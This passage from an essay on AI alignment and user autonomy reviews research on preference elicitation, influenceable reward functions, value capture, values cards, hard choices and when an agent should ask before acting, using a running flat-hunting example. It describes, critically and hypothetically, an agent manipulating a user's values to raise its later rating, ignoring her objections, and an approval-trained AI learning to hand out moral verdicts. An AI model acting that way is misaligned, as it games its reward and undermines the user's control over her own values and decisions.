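In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit a model, whereas designers normally look for a model that fits the answers. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short sections of two routes. Software had to work out the value of each thing in the game from these comparisons, without seeing the points.

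To do this, the software must make an assumption about how people judge a route. One model assumes that they add up the points gained along it (its "partial return"). Another assumes that they judge how far it falls short of the best possible play (its "regret"). In a lottery, for example, people who fit the first model would rate winning above losing, while people who fit the second would consider buying the ticket a mistake even if it won.

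| What the researchers did | Participants per group | Did answers move towards the intended model? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the total or the regret beside each route | 39–43 | Yes, for both models |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Yes for totals, no for regret |
| Changed the question | 9 | Slightly, and clearly only for totals |
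| Changed the question in a game with random outcomes | 10 | Not clearly |

Showing or teaching people the numbers brought their answers close to the intended model. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect. One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" In the game with random outcomes, a question meant to move people towards a third model unexpectedly moved them towards regret. The software generally learned better goals from the influenced answers, but it did worse with answers from people taught to judge by totals than with answers from people who had received no such training.

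Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express preferences and did not try to change their values. This is plausible for the game, because the researchers set the points. But nobody has a table of points for what the flat-hunter values. If she gives more weight to quiet after a lesson on how to compare flats, she may have learned to express a wish she already had, or she may have acquired a new one. The agent can't tell which from her answers.

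A lesson in how to answer can still help. A nurse who explains what a pain score of 7 means makes it easier for a patient to say how much it hurts. An agent could similarly tell the flat-hunter to compare two flats as they are, without guessing whether the landlord might repaint. But teaching her to convert everything into minutes of commuting would put pressure on her, because she has no good way to express how much her sister matters to her in minutes.

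The designer may also be the one who benefits from the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that even with a perfect model of how people judge, designers might want people to follow a different model that is easier to compute. In one of their tests, the regret model fitted untrained people's judgments better than the model based on totals fitted trained people's. In that case, changing the software would make more sense than training people. If training is necessary, the flat-hunter should still be able to give an answer that the lesson did not allow for, and the agent should use it.

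### When the agent changes the standard that judges it

In the standard mathematics of AI, a reward function scores outcomes and stays the same whatever the AI does. Micah Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). If an AI's actions can change what a person wants, the reward function can change too, and someone has to decide which version to use to evaluate the AI.

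Suppose an agent could do one of three things for the flat-hunter. The scores out of 10 show how good each result is by her present values and by the values she would have after a month of seeing attractive flats in the centre.

| What the agent does | By her present values | By her changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her where she is | 5 | 5 |
| Finds her a quiet flat now | 7 | 4 |
| Shows her central flats for a month, then finds her one | 3 | 9 |

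If the agent goes by her present values, it should find the quiet flat. But if it aims for the highest rating after she has moved, it should spend the month changing her values, because she would then rate her home 9, compared with 7 for the quiet flat if her values stayed the same. Always using the values she has now would prevent this, but it would also ignore changes that happen for good reasons. If she came to love the centre through a new job, the agent would still send her to the suburbs.

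Kanwal and Tran explain in their summary of Carroll's work that existing methods already favour one answer or another. Software that learns from demonstrations prioritises early preferences, training on human feedback prioritises people's judgements after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages people now. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's values. In this example, the flat-hunter would stay where she is, because each move scores below 5 in one column.

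Kanwal and Tran think AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, so they propose limits on that influence. An agent should not set the flat-hunter's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, and when she looks back, she should still endorse what happened. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. It should also limit how far her preferences move from what they would have been without it.

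To express this last limit mathematically, they measure the gap between her preferences with the agent and her preferences under some baseline, then cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose she would have kept giving quiet a weight of 40 out of 100 without the agent, but with the agent she gives it 42, 44 and 46 over three weeks. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 12. If the total allowance is 10, the agent breaks the limit in the third week, even if a gap of 6 is acceptable in any single week.

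Kanwal and Tran sketch this proposal without testing it, and leave open how to measure the gap, how large the allowance should be and what baseline to use. They also concede that a baseline can be harmful, for example if a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Like Armstrong's rule that prompts should be brief so that they change a person as little as possible, the cap limits the amount of influence but does little to restrict the kind. An hour's frank talk with her sister could change the flat-hunter more than a year of slanted listings, and be much easier to defend. Asking whether she endorses the result does not settle the matter either, because the agent may have shaped her judgement, which is also the problem with the standard of "better off, as judged by themselves".

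### Asking an AI for a verdict

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

One study measured "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that someone who hands moral judgements to an AI will end up with the AI's values in place of her own. On its four-level scale, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on values counts as mild, regularly using it to decide what is right counts as moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance", counts as severe. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. For a chatbot with 100 million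 conversations a day, that would be at least 10,000 a day.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In many of the conversations about values, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and the AI called a partner "toxic" or said who was to blame, usually without the user disagreeing.

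Sharma and colleagues did not detect any conversation in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. Their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed might never regret it. The study therefore measures how often people gave an AI the opportunity to influence their values, but not how often it did so. The classifications are also rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

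Sharma and colleagues accept that asking for a verdict is not necessarily harmful. People often ask their friends "am I wrong?" A more worrying result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. These users may simply have received the help they wanted. But an AI trained to win approval could learn from such ratings to give more verdicts, and people who got used to verdicts might come to prefer them. The AI's designers would then be treating approval that the AI had helped to produce as evidence of success.

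### Living by one's own profile

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how measurement can change people without anyone intending it. In what he calls *value capture*, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she starts to reason from the simplified version instead. Someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about her step count. A student who wanted to understand history starts to care mainly about grades.

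Nguyen worries that people who adopt a ready-made measure stop working out what they value and adjusting those values to their own lives. Institutions also tend to design measures that are easy to collect and compare, and these may not suit the person who adopts them. He does not object to all measures.

Suppose the agent shows the flat-hunter a chart of her inferred values: quiet 45%, commuting 30%, light 15%, family 10%. Family may have scored low only because most of the flats she compared were about the same distance from her sister. The chart also has no category for being tired of always having to cope. But it looks exact and came from her own answers, so she starts using it to choose. She turns down a flat near her sister because family is "only 10%", and the agent records another choice that fits the chart.

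The agent's predictions would then improve even if the chart had been wrong at the start, because she would be acting more as the chart described. A designer who checked only the predictions would conclude that the agent was learning more about her.

A profile may threaten her values less than a step count does, since it starts from her own answers and may differ from everyone else's. It could also help her think, because if she is shocked to see "family 10%", she learns that she disagrees with the chart, and perhaps why. The Swedish experiment with false political scores suggests that people can accept a badly wrong summary, but it did not test whether they went on to live by it.

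### Teachers, friends and therapists

One could reply that other people constantly shape our values, usually for the better. A teacher can get a bored pupil to love poetry, and a therapist can help a patient stop living for her father's approval. Kanwal and Tran also point to moral education and public health campaigns, which are meant to change what people want. If these influences are acceptable, it seems unfair to object when an agent does the same.

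The reply rebuts the view that an agent should have no influence at all, but we don't accept every kind of influence from people either. We distinguish a therapist from a cult leader, even if both change a person's values and that person thanks them both.

Part of the difference is whether the person knows about the attempt to change her values. A pupil knows that her teacher wants her to like poetry, and a patient goes to therapy partly to change. But an agent that shows the flat-hunter central flats for a month so that she will come to like the centre is relying on her not knowing the reason.

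Legitimate influence also usually gives a person reasons she can assess. "You'll be able to walk home from the theatre" is a reason to live in the centre, and she can decide how much she cares about it. Seeing the centre at the top of every list gives her no reason to live there. Sharma and colleagues draw on the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose approach to therapy aimed to restore people's ability to sense and act on their own values. An agent follows Rogers more closely if it asks, "You've turned down every flat with a shared garden. What puts you off?" than if it tells her, "You value privacy."

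The person must also be able to refuse. A patient can refuse her therapist's interpretation and come back next week, or find another therapist. The flat-hunter cannot really refuse her profile if the agent will show her listings only after she accepts it, or has filtered them for so long that she no longer knows what else is available.

Each of these conditions can fail to protect the flat-hunter if the others are missing. An agent could disclose its aim on page 14 of its terms, or give her excellent reasons for the centre while hiding every reason against it. Some harmless influence also does not meet them. A woman who shares a flat with a jazz musician may come to love jazz without being told of a plan or given an argument, but the musician did not choose each tune for its effect on her. Young children are a different exception, because they cannot yet assess reasons or refuse, and somebody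 has to bring them up. We can still ask whether their parents are helping them become able to do both. This exception does not apply to the flat-hunter, who is an adult and asked for help finding somewhere to live.

Suppose she comes home from hospital and tells the agent that she isn't a quiet person after all. The agent can show her the answers that suggested she was, and she may decide it was partly right. But if she still disagrees and the agent keeps filtering for quiet because her clicks fit the chart, she can object but can't stop it.

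## Which ways of asking and acting leave the person in charge?

A working delete button would let the flat-hunter stop the agent from filtering for quiet after she has objected, but she can delete only what she has noticed. Researchers have proposed ways of asking that should reduce wrong guesses, and ways of acting that leave more of the decisions to her. A proposal can be good for non-alienation, because it finds her a home that fits her commitments, and still do little for her sovereignty, which is her right to make the final decision.

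### Asking for reasons

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out what a record of choices misses (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about patients should count, then chose between two patients three times and explained each choice. The first pair differed only in two features the participant had just called relevant. The other two pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers.

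The explanations included much that a weighted sum of features leaves out. Half the participants used cut-offs or otherwise adjusted a feature before counting it. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because the suffering seemed enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. A weighted sum would count two children twice as much as one. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others thought dependants mattered only if the children were young.

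People also counted the same feature for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign that the patient urgently needed a kidney, some took it as a measure of how much the patient had suffered, and others thought whoever had waited longest should go first. A model could assign all these people the same weight for waiting time, but they would disagree about a patient who had waited years in fairly good health.

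A click also doesn't show whether the person had doubts. One participant chose a patient with a dependant and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves. One of them had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then noticed that they were using those hours to judge the patient's quality of life.

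A more flexible model could learn cut-offs from enough choices, though Keswani and colleagues point out that people would find it harder to inspect. The flat-hunter could instead tell her agent that noise bothers her only if the bedroom faces the street. The agent can then apply her reason to flats she has never seen, which makes it more likely to find a home that fits her. Explaining her reason does less for her sovereignty, because the agent still decides how to act on it.

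The main difficulty is that people's explanations can be wrong. Participants in Lund argued fluently for answers they had never given. Keswani and colleagues accept that they could not detect considerations people left unspoken. They also found that participants often confused how they had chosen with how they thought a hospital should choose, and they did not test whether using the explanations would improve a model's predictions of people's choices. An agent should therefore check the reasons people give. For example, it could show the flat-hunter a flat on a noisy street with the bedroom at the back. If she turns it down because of the noise, either she was wrong about her reason or the agent misunderstood it, and the agent can ask again.

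### Values in her own words

An agent that knows a person's reason for one choice may still not know which value lies behind it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to help people put their values into words and check the result. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely useful for something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but values being able to talk intimately there.

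Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask an AI, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what the AI should consider in its reply. GPT-4 interviewed them about their answer. If they answered with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. It then drafted a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what someone with that value pays attention to. The participant could edit the card until it seemed right.

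The list makes a card more precise than a word like "honesty". One honest person watches for the limits of her evidence, while another watches for ways her listener might misunderstand her. An AI that knew only that both valued honesty could easily give one of them the wrong kind of help.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, 97% arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. In a second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. Their judgements formed a "moral graph" of 85 values joined by 100 links, which developers could use to train a model. When participants saw their own value's position in the graph, 89% thought it was fair.

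These figures are encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a description that is wrong, as most participants did with the false political scores in Sweden. Participants in the trial also endorsed values written for a different question about as often as those written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards were so agreeable that they suited almost any question. The trial would have been more convincing if the researchers had reversed the meaning of a line on some of the cards and counted how many people noticed.

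Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to extend this approach to personal assistants, markets and government. They argue that a ranking of options cannot show whether someone puts her career first out of ambition or under pressure from others. They also argue that a bare instruction such as "be helpful" is too vague to guide an AI reliably. They would record a value as the things a person attends to when she chooses. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant would find out whether she means enjoying exercise or improving her test results. The user should be able to inspect and contest what the assistant records. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

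The flat-hunter's card about her sister might list "evenings when either of us can drop in without planning" and "whether I'm always the one who has to cope". This is much better for non-alienation than asking her to compare flats, which gave her no way to say the second.

But an AI drafts the card. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accepted as suggestions. Their warning is about values stored as plain text, but it applies to cards too. Approving a fluent paragraph is easier than writing one, so a tired renter may approve a card that is only roughly right. The agent could first ask her for a sentence of her own and keep it next to the draft, so she can see what the AI has added.

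Cards do less to keep her in charge. She controls how the agent describes her values, but the agent can't tell from two approved cards what to do when no flat satisfies both. With the moral graph, other people would settle such conflicts by judging which value is wiser. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that answers millions of strangers, but a majority of strangers has no right to decide how close to her sister she should live.

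### Returning hard choices

The agent may be unable to settle the conflict because the conflict has no answer yet. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang defines a hard choice as one between options that can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports that she accepts that one length must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but thinks values allow this fourth relation.

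The quiet flat and the one near her sister may be on a par for the flat-hunter. If taking £10 off either rent leaves her just as torn, the flats are not equally good, as with Thoma's extra square metre. Chang (2025), in the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, argues that being torn need not mean one option is better and she doesn't know which. Someone who tastes a jasmine tea and a rooibos is the authority on which tastes better to her at that moment. She may still find that neither does, and that slightly improving one would not change this, because they taste so different.

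In Chang's view, a person facing a hard choice can *commit* to an option. By putting herself behind some feature of it, she gives it a value for her that it did not have before. If the flat-hunter commits to being a sister who lives close by, the nearby flat becomes the better one for her, and she gains a reason to keep her Sundays free. She can instead *drift* into the nearby flat, choosing it for its good points without standing behind the choice. The two flats then remain on a par, and her next choice between family and quiet is just as open.

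If Chang is right, the agent has to wait for the flat-hunter to commit, even if it can forecast her choice perfectly. Until she commits, the nearby flat is not better for her, so an agent that acts on the forecast is acting on a value that does not exist yet. Chang adds that it matters that people create their own values, much as it matters that they reach their own moral conclusions. This comes close to what Enoch asked for, because the home would fit the flat-hunter's commitments as a result of her own decision.

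A machine has to recognise a hard choice before it can hand it back to the person. Chang suggests that it might give each value a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose the machine scores three flats out of 10 for quiet and for closeness to family, and the flat-hunter's answers fit any weight for family between 40% and 60% of the total.

| Flat | Quiet | Family | Total if family counts for 40% | Total if family counts for 60% |
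|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flat | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Flat near her sister | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Ground-floor flat | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The ground-floor flat comes last at either weight, so the agent can drop it. The order of the other two depends on the weight. If more questions do not narrow the range, the agent can try taking £10 off each rent. It should also repeat the test on another day, since people's answers to close questions are often unstable.

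Ordinary agents do not make this distinction. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that when an agent combines several aims into one score, it always finds a winner or a tie. The agent could instead list every option that no other option beats on every aim, but this list would include options that are clearly worse than others. For example, it would include a windowless cupboard if that were the quietest room in the city, even though nobody would find it hard to choose a decent flat instead.

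In Chang's example, a hiring program has to rank two candidates, Arun and Bing. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The program marks the choice as hard and passes it to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun first, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee drifts towards Arun, the program ranks him first this time but still treats the pair as a hard choice.

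There is little evidence yet of how well this works. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified models, along with a prototype app that would take people through the values at stake in their own hard choices. The McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, a notice for a 2026 lecture by Chang, describes the work as under way. Neither reports a trial with users.

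The proposal could also interrupt people far too often. Wang argues that asking a human is not enough in many settings. A driverless car, for example, has to select a path at every moment. Wang also thinks it is fine to choose arbitrarily when little is at stake, such as between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Chang thinks the options in a hard choice never make it permissible to flip a coin, but that something else, such as being in a hurry, may. She accepts that her design would be slow and suggests that machines could skip hard cases that make little difference. Somebody then has to decide which cases those are. The flat-hunter may not care which of two equally distant gyms she lives near, but her agent should not assume that her sister feels the same.

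The agent also cannot tell whether she has committed or drifted, because she taps the same flat either way. If it gives family more weight from then on, it may be following a policy she never adopted. It would need to ask whether she wants family to count for more in future or was deciding only about this flat.

### The rules of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would give a general-purpose assistant several duties, including leaving hard choices to the user. The paper proposes that developers train such systems to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy each user's inferred preferences as fully as possible. The assistant would still learn what the flat-hunter likes, but it would use this within rules that do not depend on her preferences, much as a solicitor acts on a client's wishes within professional rules.

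A good assistant in this sense does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, or apply her preferences in one part of her life to another without good reason. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and does not pretend to know which is best. It lets her values change but does not manipulate them. It also considers other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

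The paper supports this with arguments, not an experiment. It observes that developers already do something similar. People who rate a model's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness usually judge them against a standard rather than report what they would like for themselves. This suggests that developers can train a model to follow a standard, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way would leave its users in charge.

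Rules protect sovereignty better than estimates do. If the agent may not sign a lease without an instruction, it has to ask the flat-hunter even when it estimates that she probably wouldn't mind. Demski wanted his consent-based robot to provide similar protection. An assistant could follow every rule and still show her forty flats she hates, so rules do less for non-alienation.

The paper argues that everyone with a stake in the rules should negotiate and agree on them, but at present AI companies largely write their own, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution. Wider consultation may not be enough. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* (2025) summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument about giving AI its values through crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, or written constitutions. They argue that none of these methods can justify an AI's morally controversial outputs,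 or make them politically legitimate, when people reasonably disagree.

The rules can also move paternalism from the agent to whoever writes them. Suppose a committee writes that a good assistant steers people away from living alone. The agent no longer has to judge what is good for the flat-hunter, because the committee has already decided for her and millions of others without having met her. On Shiffrin's definition, this is paternalistic if the committee thought its judgement better than hers. *Beyond Preferences* suggests that an assistant might dissuade an angry user from acting against their "better nature". That is easy to accept if the user wants to hurt somebody, but the same phrase could justify talking the flat-hunter out of living alone.

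The problem is smaller if the rules restrict the assistant and not the user. People who disagree about whether it is good to live alone can still agree that an agent should reveal who is paying it, ask before it signs anything, and stop when told. These rules also reflect somebody's view of how assistants should behave, and they will irritate a person who never wants to be asked. But she can waive the requirement to ask, for example by letting the agent sign contracts worth less than £1,500. A rule about how to live is much harder for her to escape if the assistant silently applies it when choosing which flats to show her.

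### Guesses she can see and withdraw

An assistant with good rules still has to guess most of the details, and it could show the flat-hunter its guesses. If it guessed that she wants quiet, it might show that it made this guess in March after she turned down four flats, uses it only to order listings, and will delete it once she signs a lease. She could correct the guess, limit its use further or delete it herself.

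Deleting the guess has to change what the agent does. If the agent infers "quiet" again that evening from the same four refusals, the deletion has had no effect. The agent should also bring back the flats it had hidden, or she will still be choosing from a list shaped by the old guess. Even then, deleting a guess such as "near family" comes too late if the agent has already acted on it in a way it cannot undo, such as signing a lease or sending an email.

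A visible guess can also influence her, as the model's explanation influenced one man in the 20-person chat study. But hardly anyone will read a list of sixty guesses. It would be more useful for the agent to raise a guess when it is about to matter, though the agent would then have to decide when to interrupt her.

One simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of interrupting:

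chance of being wrong × loss if wrong > cost of asking

Suppose an interruption costs the flat-hunter £3 worth of time and attention. The other figures are also invented.

| What the agent might do | Chance that it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a viewing for Saturday | 20% | £10 | £2 | No |
| Hide all flats with shared gardens | 10% | £100 | £10 | Yes |
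| Sign a lease | 5% | £2,000 | £100 | Yes |
| Sign a lease, with a much better model of her | 0.1% | £2,000 | £2 | No |

The rule sensibly requires less certainty for a viewing than for a lease. The agent would have to be more than 99.85% sure before signing a lease without asking (3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%). But its confidence may be mistaken, since it depends partly on the designer's settings. An overconfident agent will ask too little and miss the answers that would have corrected it.

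The rule also assumes that her reply will prevent the mistake. If she answers in a hurry, the chance of a mistake might fall only from 5% to 3%, so asking would save her £40 on average instead of £100. That still justifies the £3 cost of asking, but one long question at a quiet moment might save her more than several quick ones. Frequent interruptions also make her answers less reliable, because someone who has approved thirty requests in a day will probably approve the next without reading it. The agent can save small questions for the evening and interrupt her only for those that cannot wait.

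The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Under the rule, the agent asks less as its predictions improve, until it signs leases without consulting her. The calculation counts only the harm from a bad result. If it also matters that she decides, she loses something even when the agent guesses correctly. The students who used OpenClaw for chores seem to have felt this loss when they regretted even successful actions that it had not shown them first.

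We could try to repair the rule by adding the value of having the say:

(chance of being wrong × loss if wrong) + value of having the say > cost of asking

If the flat-hunter values having the say about her lease at £50, the agent should ask her even if it is certain of her answer. For a viewing, she might value it at only 50p, which would bring the total to £2.50, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Counting the value of having the say is an improvement, and it may be good enough for most small decisions.

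But the £50 is one of the agent's estimates, and it could be too low. The repaired rule also lets the agent decide without her whenever asking costs enough. On Enoch's account, she should have the final say about her home, even if she would not pay much for it. And if, as Chang's account allows, the nearby flat becomes better for the flat-hunter only when she commits to it, then before she decides there is no right answer for the agent to guess, and "chance of being wrong" has no clear meaning.

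The flat-hunter can tell the agent at the start which decisions it must bring to her, however sure it is, so that she doesn't have to put a value on each one. She might require it to ask before signing a lease or writing to her sister, and let it use the calculation for viewings and the order of the listings. She should also say what it must do if a landlord wants an answer by midnight and she is asleep. If she would rather lose the flat than have the agent choose her home, the agent should let the flat go, even if it is almost certain she would have said yes.
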